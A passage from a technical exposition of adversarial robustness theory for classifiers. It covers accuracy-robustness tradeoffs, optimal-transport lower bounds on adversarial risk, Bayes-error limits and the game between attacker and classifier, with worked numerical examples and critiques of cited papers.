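In one dimension, if the classes have densities, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose regions are intervals longer than 2ε. Frank can therefore find all of these classifiers, up to equivalence, by listing the points that satisfy the condition, forming the possible sets of intervals and comparing their risks. Much less is known in higher dimensions. Uniqueness also matters for training because it determines whether minimising a convex surrogate loss under attack reliably leads to an adversarial Bayes classifier.

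### A conflict in 401 coordinates

We can work out the next example in full. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow Gaussians with means μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. One coordinate of μ is 2 and the other 400 are 0.1. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

For an input of class y, a linear classifier's score y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right, and it follows a Gaussian with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. The attacker's best change moves every coordinate by ε and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁ for every input, so the adversarial risk is

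$$R_\varepsilon(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1-w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right).$$

The Bayes classifier uses w = μ. Its mean score is 4 + 400 × 0.01 = 8, with a standard deviation of √8 ≈ 2.83, so its standard risk is Φ(−2.83) = 0.23%. Since ‖μ‖₁ is 2 + 40 = 42, the attack lowers the score by 8.4. The mean score falls to −0.4, and the adversarial risk is Φ(0.14), about 56%.

Nearly all of this damage comes through the weak coordinates. They supply half of the mean score, 4 out of 8, but they account for 8 of the 8.4 that the attacker takes away. A classifier that uses the strong coordinate alone has a standard risk of Φ(−2) = 2.3% and an adversarial risk of Φ(−1.8) = 3.6%. Other weights give results in between:

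| Weight on each weak coordinate, if the strong one has weight 1 | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (Bayes classifier) | 0.23% | 56% |
| 0.03 | 0.30% | 30% |
| 0.02 | 0.47% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.93% | 8.5% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 3.6% |

The first steps away from the Bayes classifier reduce the adversarial risk from 56% to 18% and raise the standard risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. The last step in the table raises the standard risk by more than a percentage point and reduces the adversarial risk by only about five points.

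Under attack, a coordinate with mean μᵢ adds at most |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε) to the mean score. This bound is negative for the weak coordinates, so the best linear classifier gives them zero weight. No nonlinear classifier does better than 3.6% either.

At smaller budgets, the weak coordinates are worth keeping. The best weights are proportional to |μᵢ| − ε wherever this is positive, with the same signs as the means. At ε = 0.05, these weights raise the standard risk from 0.23% to 0.35% and lower the adversarial risk from 1.8% to 1.4%, so the conflict between the two risks is small.

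### The model of Tsipras and colleagues

The best-known example of this conflict comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their data also consist of one strong feature and many weak ones, but with different assumptions about each:

| | 401-coordinate example | Tsipras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | Gaussian with mean ±2 | Exactly ±1, equal to the label with probability p |
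| Its error when used alone | 2.3%, or 3.6% under attack | 1 − p, with or without an attack if ε is below 1 |
| Weak features | 400 Gaussians with means ±0.1 | d Gaussians with means ±m, where m is at least 3/√d |
| Their error when used alone | 2.3% | At most 0.13% |
| Budget (ℓ∞) | 0.2, twice the weak mean | At least 2m |

If a classifier's standard risk is at most r, its accuracy under attack is provably at most r·p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The bound holds for all classifiers, including nonlinear ones, regardless of the amount of training data.

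The reason is that the attacker can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, by shifting their means from m to −m or the reverse. Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features point to −1. It may be an unaltered input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, as it is for 5% of that class, or an attacked input of class +1 whose strong feature is right, as it is for 95% of that class. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases. If it outputs −1, it is right on the 5% and wrong on the 95%, and the ratio 95/5 gives the factor of 19.

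The conflict is much harsher in the Tsipras model than in the 401-coordinate example. The Bayes classifier in the 401-coordinate example has a standard risk of 0.23% and an accuracy under attack of 44%. At the same standard risk, no classifier in the Tsipras model can exceed 4.4% accuracy under attack. The difference is partly due to the strong coordinate. In the 401-coordinate example it is Gaussian, so it indicates the class more clearly for some inputs than for others, and a large value can outweigh the attacked weak coordinates. In the Tsipras model, the strong feature is equally reliable for every input.

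The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on p being below 1. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone. The theorem therefore shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict if we assume that nothing the attacker leaves intact determines the class almost perfectly. The robustness of human vision is evidence against this assumption for images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models are more accurate than humans on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

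In their experiments, adversarial training on a small number of images improved standard accuracy, most clearly for handwritten digits. On the full training sets it reduced standard accuracy, so a shortage of training images did not cause the loss. This fits the theory, but an imperfect training method could produce the same pattern, as it did on Richardson and Weiss's symmetric faces.

A simpler experiment is closer to the model. Linear classifiers trained on digits without adversarial training were robust when they used only the pixels that were well correlated with the label. Adding less correlated pixels raised standard accuracy and reduced robustness, much as in the table of weights above.

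Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, point out that adversarial training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at 8/255, a perturbation too small to change what an image shows. They suggest that the networks are often too small to be both accurate and robust. If so, the drop in accuracy comes from the model, and we can infer little from it about the data.

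### When accuracy and robustness agree

The conflict in 401 coordinates depends on the attacker's norm. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker's best change lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂, and the adversarial risk becomes

$$R_\varepsilon(w)=\Phi\!\left(\varepsilon-\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right).$$

An ℓ2 attack shifts every linear classifier's score by the same number of standard deviations, so the weights that are best without an attack are also best with one. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the Bayes classifier's risk rises only from 0.23% to 0.43%. An ℓ∞ attacker with the same budget is much stronger because it can change all 401 coordinates by 0.2, which moves the input by about 4 in the ℓ2 norm, while the boundary is only 2.83 from each mean.

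The conflict between accuracy with and without an attack disappears when the attacker's norm matches the shape of the noise. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the attacker's budget must be measured relative to the noise in each direction. An ℓ∞ attacker also causes no conflict if the noise is spherical and every coordinate of μ has the same size, as in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, because the best weights are then all equal in size with or without an attack.

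In one dimension all the usual norms coincide. For two equally common Gaussians with the same variance, Frank shows that the midpoint between the means is the optimal threshold without an attack, and that it stays optimal under attack until ε reaches half the distance between the means. Beyond that, always predicting the same class is better.

There is also no conflict if the classes are at least 2ε apart, as Kim and Wang note, because the Bayes classifier's boundary can then lie beyond the attacker's reach. When the classes touch, even a difference in their frequencies can cause a conflict. In Kim and Wang's example, one class is uniform on the left half of a unit square, and the other, which is more common, is uniform on the right half.

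The Bayes classifier separates the classes perfectly at the vertical line through the middle. Suppose 70% of the data belong to the right-hand class and ε is 0.1. The attacker can then reach a fifth of each class, so the Bayes classifier's adversarial risk is 20%. The optimal boundary under attack lies 0.1 further to the left. It protects the common class completely, and the adversarial risk falls to 12%. But the new boundary misclassifies a fifth of the rare class even without an attack, which raises the standard risk from 0 to 6%.

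Kim and Wang avoid the problem by forbidding changes that cross the Bayes classifier's boundary, much as Suggala and colleagues did. This offers no protection against an attacker who makes those changes anyway.

### Choosing among optimal classifiers

Adversarial Bayes classifiers for the same distribution can differ in standard risk. In the example with uniform inputs, all thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2 have an adversarial risk of 40%, but their standard risk rises from 25% at 0 to 30% at either end. The threshold at 0 is also the Bayes classifier, so robustness doesn't require a higher standard risk here. Someone who picked 0.2 would conclude that it raises standard risk by five percentage points.

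In another of Frank's examples, choosing carefully among the classifiers with optimal adversarial risk reduces the loss of standard accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. Class −1 makes up 10% of the data and is uniform between −0.25 and 0.25. Class +1 is uniform over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At ε = 0.125, always answering +1 has the optimal adversarial risk, 10%. Answering −1 between −0.125 and 0.125 has the same adversarial risk, because class +1 cannot be moved into that interval and every input of class −1 can be moved out of it. But the standard risk falls from 10% to 5%. Frank puts the difference at close to 20 percentage points, which must be a mistake, since class −1 contains only 10% of the data.

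This second example is unique up to degeneracy, so uniqueness in Frank's sense does not determine the standard risk. It also shows that removing thin regions can raise the standard risk. The interval is at most 2ε long, so deleting it never raises the adversarial risk, but here the deletion doubles the standard risk. To keep the interval, a learner that minimises adversarial risk would need standard risk as a tie-breaker.

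## The lowest error any classifier can reach under attack

Finding an adversarial Bayes classifier requires searching over every way of dividing up the input space, which is practical only in simple cases. The classifier's adversarial risk is often easier to find. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows that with two classes, this risk depends only on how much of one class the attacker can make indistinguishable from the other.

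### Inputs that the attacker can merge

If two inputs of opposite class are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. A classifier gives only one answer there, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. If a dataset contains k such pairs with no input in common, every classifier makes at least k errors under attack.

Suppose class A has inputs at 0, 1, 4 and 10 on a line, and class B has inputs at 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 13. Without an attacker, a classifier can get all eight right. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.5 can bring 1 and 1.5 to the same point, and likewise 4 and 4.5, but no other pair from opposite classes. A classifier gives only one answer at each point, so it gets at least one input in each of these pairs wrong, which makes at least 2 errors in 8. A rule that answers A only within 0.5 of 0 or 10 makes exactly two errors, at 1 and 4.

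With a budget of 1.5, the attacker can merge inputs that are up to 3 apart, and some of the possible pairs now share an input. Pairing 4 with 1.5, for example, leaves no partner for 0 or 1. At most three pairs can be formed at once, such as 0 with 1.5, 4 with 4.5 and 10 with 7, so every classifier makes at least three errors. A classifier that labels inputs below 2.75 as A and those above it as B makes exactly three, at 1.5, 4 and 10.

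The best pairing and the best classifier agree in both cases because of a theorem by König and Egerváry. It says that when members of one group can be paired only with certain members of another, the largest number of pairs that share no member equals the smallest number of members whose removal leaves no possible pairs. At a budget of 1.5, removing the inputs 1.5, 4 and 10 leaves no class A input within 3 of a class B input. A classifier can therefore protect all five remaining inputs by answering A within 1.5 of the remaining A inputs and B everywhere else. It gets only the removed inputs wrong.

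For a general distribution with two equally common classes, we pair probability instead of counting inputs. A pairing π matches each input x of one class with an input x′ of the other, and it costs 1 if they are more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise. The theorem is

$$R_\varepsilon^*=\frac12\Big(1-\min_\pi\ \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\|x-x'\|>2\varepsilon\big]\Big),$$

where R*_ε is the optimal adversarial risk. The minimum is an optimal transport cost, and it equals the share of each class that the attacker cannot merge with the other. In the example with a budget of 1.5, one input in four has no partner, which gives a risk of (1 − 1/4)/2, or 3 in 8.

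One direction of the proof is short. Call an input safe if the classifier gets it right after every change within the budget. Two paired inputs can both be safe only if they are more than 2ε apart, so for any pairing,

$$\Pr[x\text{ safe}]+\Pr[x'\text{ safe}]\ \le\ 1+\Pr\big[\|x-x'\|>2\varepsilon\big].$$

Half of the left-hand side is the accuracy under attack, so every classifier's risk is at least the value in the theorem. To prove the other direction, Bhagoji and colleagues use the duality theory of optimal transport, which gives a second optimisation problem with the same value. Here, that problem has a solution that takes only the values 0 and 1, and they turn this solution into a classifier.

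Unlike the argument from concentration of measure, this theorem doesn't assume that the classifier makes errors on unaltered inputs. It can therefore imply that every classifier makes errors under attack, even when some classifier makes none on unaltered inputs, as with the eight points.

If one class is more common than the other, some of it has to stay unpaired. The optimal risk is then the largest amount of probability that can be paired. In the earlier three-point example, 20% of the data were at 1, within reach of the 40% at 0. All of that 20% can be paired, so the optimal risk is 20%, and we can find it without comparing classifiers. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, treat the case of unequal classes as an optimal partial transport problem.

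*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives a lower bound on error for any rule about which inputs an attacker may swap for which. For attacks limited by distance, the basic version of the bound pairs inputs at most ε apart, so the attacker can move one input of each pair onto the other. This bound is valid but can be lower than the true minimum. With a budget of 1.5, only two of the pairs on the line are close enough, while the true minimum is three errors.

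The 2ε version requires a midpoint to exist. If pixels can only take whole-number values, two images that differ by one level in one pixel have no image between them, so an attacker with a budget of half a level cannot turn both into the same image.

Dohmatob also rewrites the transport cost in terms of sets, a form that Pydi and Jog had found independently for distance-based attacks. In this form, one looks for a set of inputs in one class that has too few possible partners in the other. In the example, 1.5 is the only possible partner for both 0 and 1, so one of them must stay unpaired.

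### Two Gaussian classes

For continuous distributions, solving the problem directly would require considering every pairing or every classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this for two equally common Gaussians by finding an attack and a classifier that lead to the same error, which means that neither can be improved.

Let the class means be μ and −μ, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The attacker picks one vector z within the budget, subtracts it from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. This shifts the two distributions towards each other without changing their shape, so their means become μ − z and −(μ − z). The Bayes classifier for the shifted distributions errs with probability Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂), and no classifier can do better against this attack. The attacker does the most damage by choosing z*, the allowed vector closest to μ in Euclidean distance.

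Now take the linear classifier with weights w = μ − z*. The attacker wants to lower its score as much as possible, so it looks for the allowed change δ with the largest w·δ. That change is z* itself. If some other allowed δ had a larger product with w, moving z* slightly towards δ would bring it closer to μ, but z* is already the closest allowed point. The attack therefore lowers the mean score from w·μ to w·(μ − z*) = ‖w‖₂². The standard deviation of the score is ‖w‖₂, so the adversarial risk is Φ(−‖w‖₂), the same as the lower bound. Hence

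$$R_\varepsilon^*=\Phi\Big(-\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\|\mu-z\|_2\Big).$$

If the budget is large enough to reach μ, the clouds coincide and the risk is 50%. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the formula still holds with the length of μ − z measured relative to the noise.

With an ℓ2 budget, the minimum length is ‖μ‖₂ − ε. With an ℓ∞ budget, every coordinate of μ shrinks by ε, stopping at zero. In the earlier 401-coordinate example, a budget of 0.2 leaves a length of 1.8, which proves the 3.6% limit on error there. The first part of an ℓ∞ budget shortens μ the most. In the same example, the length falls from 2.83 to 2.19 at a budget of 0.05 and to 1.90 at 0.1, but only to 1.80 at 0.2, because the weak coordinates have already reached zero.

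The formula also gives the lowest risk for a learner that has to estimate the means from n examples. Suppose, as in the earlier example for Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, that there are 10,000 coordinates and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, but that each coordinate of the mean is drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the learner's best prediction for the next input is again a pair of Gaussians, centred on plus and minus the estimated mean. Because of the noise, the learner must shrink this estimate towards zero, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 can cancel most of its coordinates.

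| Examples | Lowest possible adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 35% |
| 2 | about 12% |
| 6 | about 0.01% |

Without an attacker, one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues' two bounds differ by a factor of log d, and Bhagoji and colleagues report that their exact formula closes this gap.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, knowing which pairs of inputs the attacker can merge is no longer enough to determine the optimal risk. Kim and Kwon give an example in the plane with three equally common classes, concentrated at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The attacker can move each input a distance of up to ε = 1 in the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the two coordinates. Every two points are 2 apart, and the attacker can move all three to the origin. A classifier can only guess among the three classes there, so the optimal risk is 2/3.

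The corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2 in ordinary distance are also 2 apart, so with ε = 1 again, the attacker can merge any two at their midpoint. But no point is within 1 of all three corners. At each midpoint, a classifier that may output probabilities can give 50% to each of the two classes merged there, which guarantees every input a 50% chance of a correct answer. The optimal risk is therefore 1/2. A classifier that must give one definite answer per point can protect only one corner, so its risk is at least 2/3.

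*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) summarises a general rule that García Trillos and co-workers had found earlier. Each input has a number between 0 and 1, its guaranteed probability of a correct answer. If the attacker can move inputs of different classes to the same point, their numbers can add up to at most 1. The best accuracy under attack is the largest possible average of these numbers.

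For a finite dataset, this is a linear programme whose number of constraints grows quickly with the number of classes. Leaving out the constraints on groups of more than two points still gives a valid lower bound on the risk. For Kim and Kwon's three points, that bound would be 1/2, below the true risk of 2/3.

The 2025 paper extends the theory from error counts to other losses, mainly cross-entropy, which most networks are trained to minimise. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability v that the classifier gives to the right class. Since −log v is at least 1 − v, the error count is a lower bound on cross-entropy, but often a weak one.

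Suppose class A has inputs at 0 and 1, class B has one input at 1.5, and an attacker can move each input by up to 0.8. The attacker can then make either input of class A coincide with the input of class B. To minimise errors, a classifier answers A with certainty wherever they can meet, so it misclassifies only the input of class B and has an average error of 1/3. Under cross-entropy, that certainty would give an infinite loss on the input of class B. The best choice is a probability of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, which gives an average loss of 0.64, almost twice the bound from counting errors. García Trillos and García Trillos show that, in general, the optimal classifier for cross-entropy has the form of a softmax, the function normally used in neural networks to turn scores into probabilities.

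### Threes and sevens

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit for threes and sevens from MNIST, dresses and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses from CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images of each class. For each dataset, they calculated the distance between every pair of images from opposite classes, marked the pairs at most 2ε apart, and used a standard algorithm to find the largest matching among them.

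They compared the result with adversarially trained networks, which they attacked with projected gradient descent. This attack repeatedly alters the image to raise the loss, bringing it back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The networks for the first two datasets had three layers and classified 99.9% of unaltered images correctly. The one for CIFAR-10 had 18 layers and reached 97%.

With ℓ2 budgets, the networks had higher error than the limit on all three datasets, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all for CIFAR-10. The true gap could be larger, because a stronger attack might fool the networks more often. Training stopped converging above a budget of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. A change of length 1.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 7/255.

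Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training failed because, at those budgets, much of the data lies close to the boundary after the attack. That may be true of the networks, but it fits poorly with their limit for CIFAR-10. The limit reached 50% at a far larger budget for CIFAR-10 than for the other two datasets, yet training failed first on CIFAR-10. The budgets are not directly comparable, though, because CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values as images in the other two datasets, which makes all distances longer.

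With ℓ∞ budgets, the limit was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where it jumped to 50% because the attacker can turn any image uniform grey. The limit is therefore practically zero at the usual budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. At these budgets, the trained networks in Mahloujifar and colleagues' comparison, which had to distinguish all ten classes, misclassified 10.7% of MNIST images and 53% of CIFAR-10 images.

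### Why sampled images give a lenient limit

A limit of zero means that some classifier correctly classifies these 4,000 images under every allowed change. It could do so by memorising them, so the limit doesn't show that any classifier would do as well on new images.

An extreme case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose two equally likely classes have exactly the same distribution, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. No classifier can have an error below 50%, with or without an attacker. If we draw 2,000 inputs from each class, two random inputs are typically 78 apart, and even the closest of the four million pairs is about 73 apart. No inputs can be matched until ε is above 36, so the computed limit is zero up to that point.

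A limit computed from a sample is, on average, a lower bound on the true limit, but it may be a very weak one because the best classifier for the sample can fit chance patterns in it. Bhagoji and colleagues propose using the computed limit to decide whether a budget is large or small for a dataset. A high computed limit would be good evidence that a budget is too large, but a limit of zero is not very informative when the dimension is high and the sample is small.

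Kim and Kwon study how fast the sample catches up with the distribution. They take the classifier that is optimal for n sampled inputs and ask how much worse it does on the whole distribution than the best classifier. In d dimensions, for d of at least 3, they prove that the difference is at most a constant times

$$n^{-1/d}.$$

Halving this upper bound takes 2^d times as many inputs, which is infeasible for d = 3,072. If the data lie in a lower-dimensional set, that set's dimension replaces d. With 20 dimensions, halving the bound would take about a million times as many inputs. The actual difference may shrink faster than the bound.

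They also prove central limit theorems, which describe how the computed risk varies from one sample to the next. The deviation of the computed risk from its own average, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution for any number of classes if the dual transport problem has a unique optimal solution. This result could be used to put an error bar on a computed limit, but the average over samples can itself be far from the true risk, as Kim and Kwon acknowledge. In the coin-toss example, every sample gives zero, so the error bar would be tiny and centred on the wrong number. A second theorem uses the deviation from the true risk instead, but it requires adding noise to the data, and the true risk is then that of the noisy distribution.

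None of these theorems covers a hard budget. Kim and Kwon assume that the attacker maximises the error minus a penalty that rises smoothly with the size of the change, such as (‖δ‖/ε)² in ordinary distance. Their three-point example shows why they avoid a hard budget. If the third point moves from (−1, 0) to (−1.001, 0), the attacker can no longer merge it with either of the others, and the optimal risk drops from 2/3 to 1/3. The eight points on the line show a similar jump, from two errors just below a budget of 1.5 to three at 1.5. A computed risk that jumps like this need not converge as the sample grows.

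The smooth penalty also reduces the number of solutions. If the classes have densities and each occupies a connected region, the optimal attack is unique. With two classes, the robust classifier is also unique, unless the attacker can make all the data ambiguous. Ties are common with a hard budget, as in Frank's example with uniform inputs, where every threshold in a range was optimal.

### A harsher limit from the Bayes error

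Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. An error rate of at least 32.5% would then be unavoidable, whereas matching sampled images at the same budget gives a minimum error rate close to zero.

They compare this with certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right with a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. They report that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. It seems to be levelling off just below their limit, which looks like good support for the theory.

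They calculate the limit in three steps:

1. Estimate the density of each class.
2. Blur the densities, so that every input spreads its label evenly over all points within the budget.
3. Count as errors all the blurred data close to where the most probable class changes, plus the Bayes error of the rest.

The second step corresponds to an attacker who adds random noise. A real attacker could do that, so the Bayes error of the blurred data is a valid lower bound on adversarial risk. In tests on two synthetic two-dimensional datasets with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on one and from 5.39% to 9.66% on the other.

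However, Zhang and Sun make the stronger claim in their first theorem that training for robustness amounts to fitting the blurred data. They start the proof with a quantity that counts an input as correct only if the classifier is right at every point within the budget, but then treat it as an average over those points. This matters because an attacker looks for the worst point, which in high dimensions can be far more damaging than an average one.

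The third step makes the accuracy limit too low because it uses the budget ε twice. Suppose all inputs of class −1 are at −1, all inputs of class +1 are at 1, and ε is 0.8. Classifying each input by its sign is always correct, even under attack, so the optimal adversarial risk is zero. Blurring spreads the first class evenly from −1.8 to −0.2 and the second from 0.2 to 1.8. The formula then discards all blurred data within 0.8 of the other class's blurred region, which is the data between −0.6 and 0.6. This is a quarter of the data, so the formula limits accuracy to 75%, although classifying by sign achieves 100%.

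Results on CIFAR-10 itself also appear to contradict the limit. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues classified 70.9% of test images correctly under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. That budget covers every change that Zhang and Sun allow, because changing every pixel value by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only 0.43. If the 70.9% is accurate, the network exceeds the supposed maximum of 67.49% by more than three percentage points. A stronger attack might find more errors, but it would have to find quite a few to bring the network below that maximum. Certified accuracy can't test the limit, because a classifier can be robust on an image without anyone being able to prove it.

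Zhang and Sun's first step, kernel density estimation, is also doubtful. It puts a small bump on every training image and adds the bumps up. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, scattered through a space of 3,072 dimensions. Matching treats each image as an isolated point and finds almost no overlap between the classes. Kernel density estimation fills in the space between images, so the amount of overlap it finds depends heavily on the width of the bumps. The training images are not enough to determine the right width, because almost none of them lie where the classes might overlap.

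Zhang and Sun address the objection that the classes in real datasets are well separated. They argue that taking or compressing a photograph loses information, so some labels must be uncertain, and note that human annotators gave uncertain labels to over a third of CIFAR-10 images. This is a fair argument that the Bayes error is above zero, although annotators can also disagree because of carelessness. But the estimated Bayes errors for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are only 3.1% to 5.2%, so most of the 32.5% comes from the later steps.

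Zhang and Sun also give a stricter limit, which counts an input as not robust if its label is at all uncertain. With two Gaussian classes, every input has some chance of belonging to either class, so no classifier is robust anywhere by this standard, even if the Bayes error is one in a million and the attacker can do nothing. On one of the synthetic datasets, this measure reduced accuracy from 84.24% to less than one in ten million. Zhang and Sun take such drops as a sign that the field may need to rethink its definition of robustness, but the problem seems to lie only with this stricter definition.

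A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), relaxes the requirement so that a classifier only has to give the same answer on most of the points within the budget, for example 90% of them. For the image datasets, this raised the calculated limit on accuracy by more than 27 percentage points, almost to the limit without any attack. On CIFAR-10, the best trained network came within 0.2 points of the new limit.

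The improvement comes at the cost of protection against an attacker, who needs only one of the points where the classifier fails. They prove that an optimal classifier of this kind still withstands every change up to a smaller ℓ∞ budget of

$$\varepsilon\,\big(1-(2\kappa)^{1/n}\big),$$

where κ is the share of points on which it may fail and n is the number of dimensions. With κ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, this is about 0.05% of the original budget.

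## The zero-sum game between attacker and classifier

The attack and classifier that Bhagoji and colleagues matched for two Gaussian classes are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. Whether such a pair exists for other data depends on which classifiers and attacks the rules allow.

### Who commits first

The designer chooses from a set of classifiers, which may contain two classifiers, all linear ones or every possible one. A pure strategy is a single classifier from this set. A mixed strategy μ is a randomised classifier. The designer draws a classifier f from μ for each input, and the attacker knows μ but not which f is drawn.

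An attacker's pure strategy sends each labelled input to one point at most ε away. With a mixed strategy, the attacker can send copies of the same input to different points at random. Either way, the attacker turns the data distribution P into an altered distribution Q. The payoff is the probability of an error,

$$r(\mu,Q)=\Pr_{f\sim\mu,\ (x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)\ne y\big].$$

Three values matter:

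$$D=\max_Q\min_\mu r(\mu,Q),\qquad V_{\text{rand}}=\min_\mu\max_Q r(\mu,Q),\qquad V_{\text{det}}=\min_f\max_Q r(f,Q).$$

The attacker commits first in D. The designer commits first in the other two, to a randomised classifier in V_rand and to a single one in V_det. If the designer has no best choice, the minimum stands for the lowest value it can approach. When the set contains every classifier, V_det is the optimal adversarial risk. The three values are always in the order

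$$D\ \le\ V_{\text{rand}}\ \le\ V_{\text{det}}.$$

The second inequality holds because a single classifier is a mixture that puts all its probability on one rule. For the first, let Q be any attack and μ any mixture. A designer who sees Q before choosing can achieve an error of at most r(μ, Q), which is at most the error of μ under the worst attack against it. Since this is true for every Q and μ, D cannot exceed V_rand. The duality gap is the difference between the designer-first value and D.

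Randomness can help only the player who commits first, because the player who moves second can always do as well without it. If the classifier moves second, it knows the attacker's strategy Q. A mixture's error against Q is the average of its members' errors, so at least one member does as well alone. If the attacker moves second, it knows the classifier's mixture μ and can shift each input to the point within reach where μ errs most often.

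### An example with three inputs

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three points on a line. Half of the data are at 0 and belong to class −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, both in class +1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. The designer has only two classifiers. The left rule outputs +1 for inputs below −0.5, and the right rule outputs +1 for inputs above 0.5.

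Each rule misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered data and all of the data under attack. Against the left rule, the attacker moves inputs from 0 to −1, where the rule outputs +1, and from −1 to 0, where it outputs −1. The rule already misclassifies the inputs at 1.

Now suppose the designer tosses a fair coin to pick a rule for each input. The classifier still gets every class +1 input wrong, because the attacker can move them all to 0, where both rules output −1. But for the inputs that start at 0, the attacker has to guess which rule the coin will pick. Moving an input left causes an error only under the left rule, and moving it right causes an error only under the right rule, so half of these attacks fail. The adversarial risk is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

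If the attacker commits first and always moves the inputs at 0 to the right, the designer picks the left rule and classifies them all correctly, so the error is 1/2. If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each of these inputs, the error is 3/4 whichever rule the designer picks. The attacker's and designer's coin tosses together form a mixed equilibrium.

When the designer may use any classifier, however, the game has a pure equilibrium in which the classifier always answers −1 and the attacker moves every input to 0. The constant classifier errs only on class +1, whatever the attacker does, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. The attack guarantees the same risk against any classifier, because both classes are equally common at 0 and any answer there, random or not, is wrong half the time.

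| Who commits first | Error with the two rules | Error with all classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, without randomness | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Attacker, with randomness (D) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Designer, with randomness (V_rand) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Designer, without randomness (V_det) | 1 | 1/2 |

Randomisation reduces the risk from 1 to 3/4 only because the two rules are so poor. The constant rule is simpler than either and has a lower risk than the mixture.

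A simulation in the same paper has the same weakness. Class −1 is a round Gaussian at the centre of a plane, class +1 consists of two such Gaussians, one 3 units to the left and the other 3 units to the right, and the designer mixes ten linear classifiers. The best mixture did strictly better than the best single classifier at ℓ2 budgets above 2. But at any budget of 1.5 or more, the attacker can make the classes identical by moving half of class −1 to each side and both parts of class +1 inwards. A classifier that always gives the same answer then does as well as any mixture.

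### When the order of play stops mattering

The main theorem of Meunier and colleagues says that D = V_rand for any set of classifiers, provided both players may randomise. It makes three assumptions:

- The inputs lie in a space where closed balls are compact, such as ordinary d-dimensional space.
- The loss is measurable and lies between 0 and some fixed maximum.
- The loss is upper semicontinuous in the input, so it can jump up at a point but not down. For error counts, this means that an input exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error.

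Neural networks with continuous activation functions satisfy the third assumption if we count errors in this way.

The proof uses the fact that the payoff is linear in Q when μ is fixed, and linear in μ when Q is fixed. It also requires the set of altered distributions to be convex and compact. The set is convex because choosing between two attacks at random is also an attack. Compactness means that every sequence of attacks has a subsequence that converges to an allowed attack. Under these conditions, the order of play makes no difference, by a minimax theorem of Fan. The argument fails for single classifiers because they do not form a convex set; for example, the set {left rule, right rule} contains nothing halfway between the two rules.

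The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the designer may not. For example, suppose all inputs belong to class +1 and are uniform between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1. The designer's set of rules contains, for each n from 2 upwards, the rule that outputs −1 for inputs below 1/n and +1 otherwise. This rule has adversarial risk 0.1 + 1/n, so the designer can get arbitrarily close to 0.1, but no rule or mixture in the set reaches it. In such cases the theorem gives an approximate equilibrium, in which the designer uses a mixture whose adversarial risk is within δ of D, for any chosen δ above 0.

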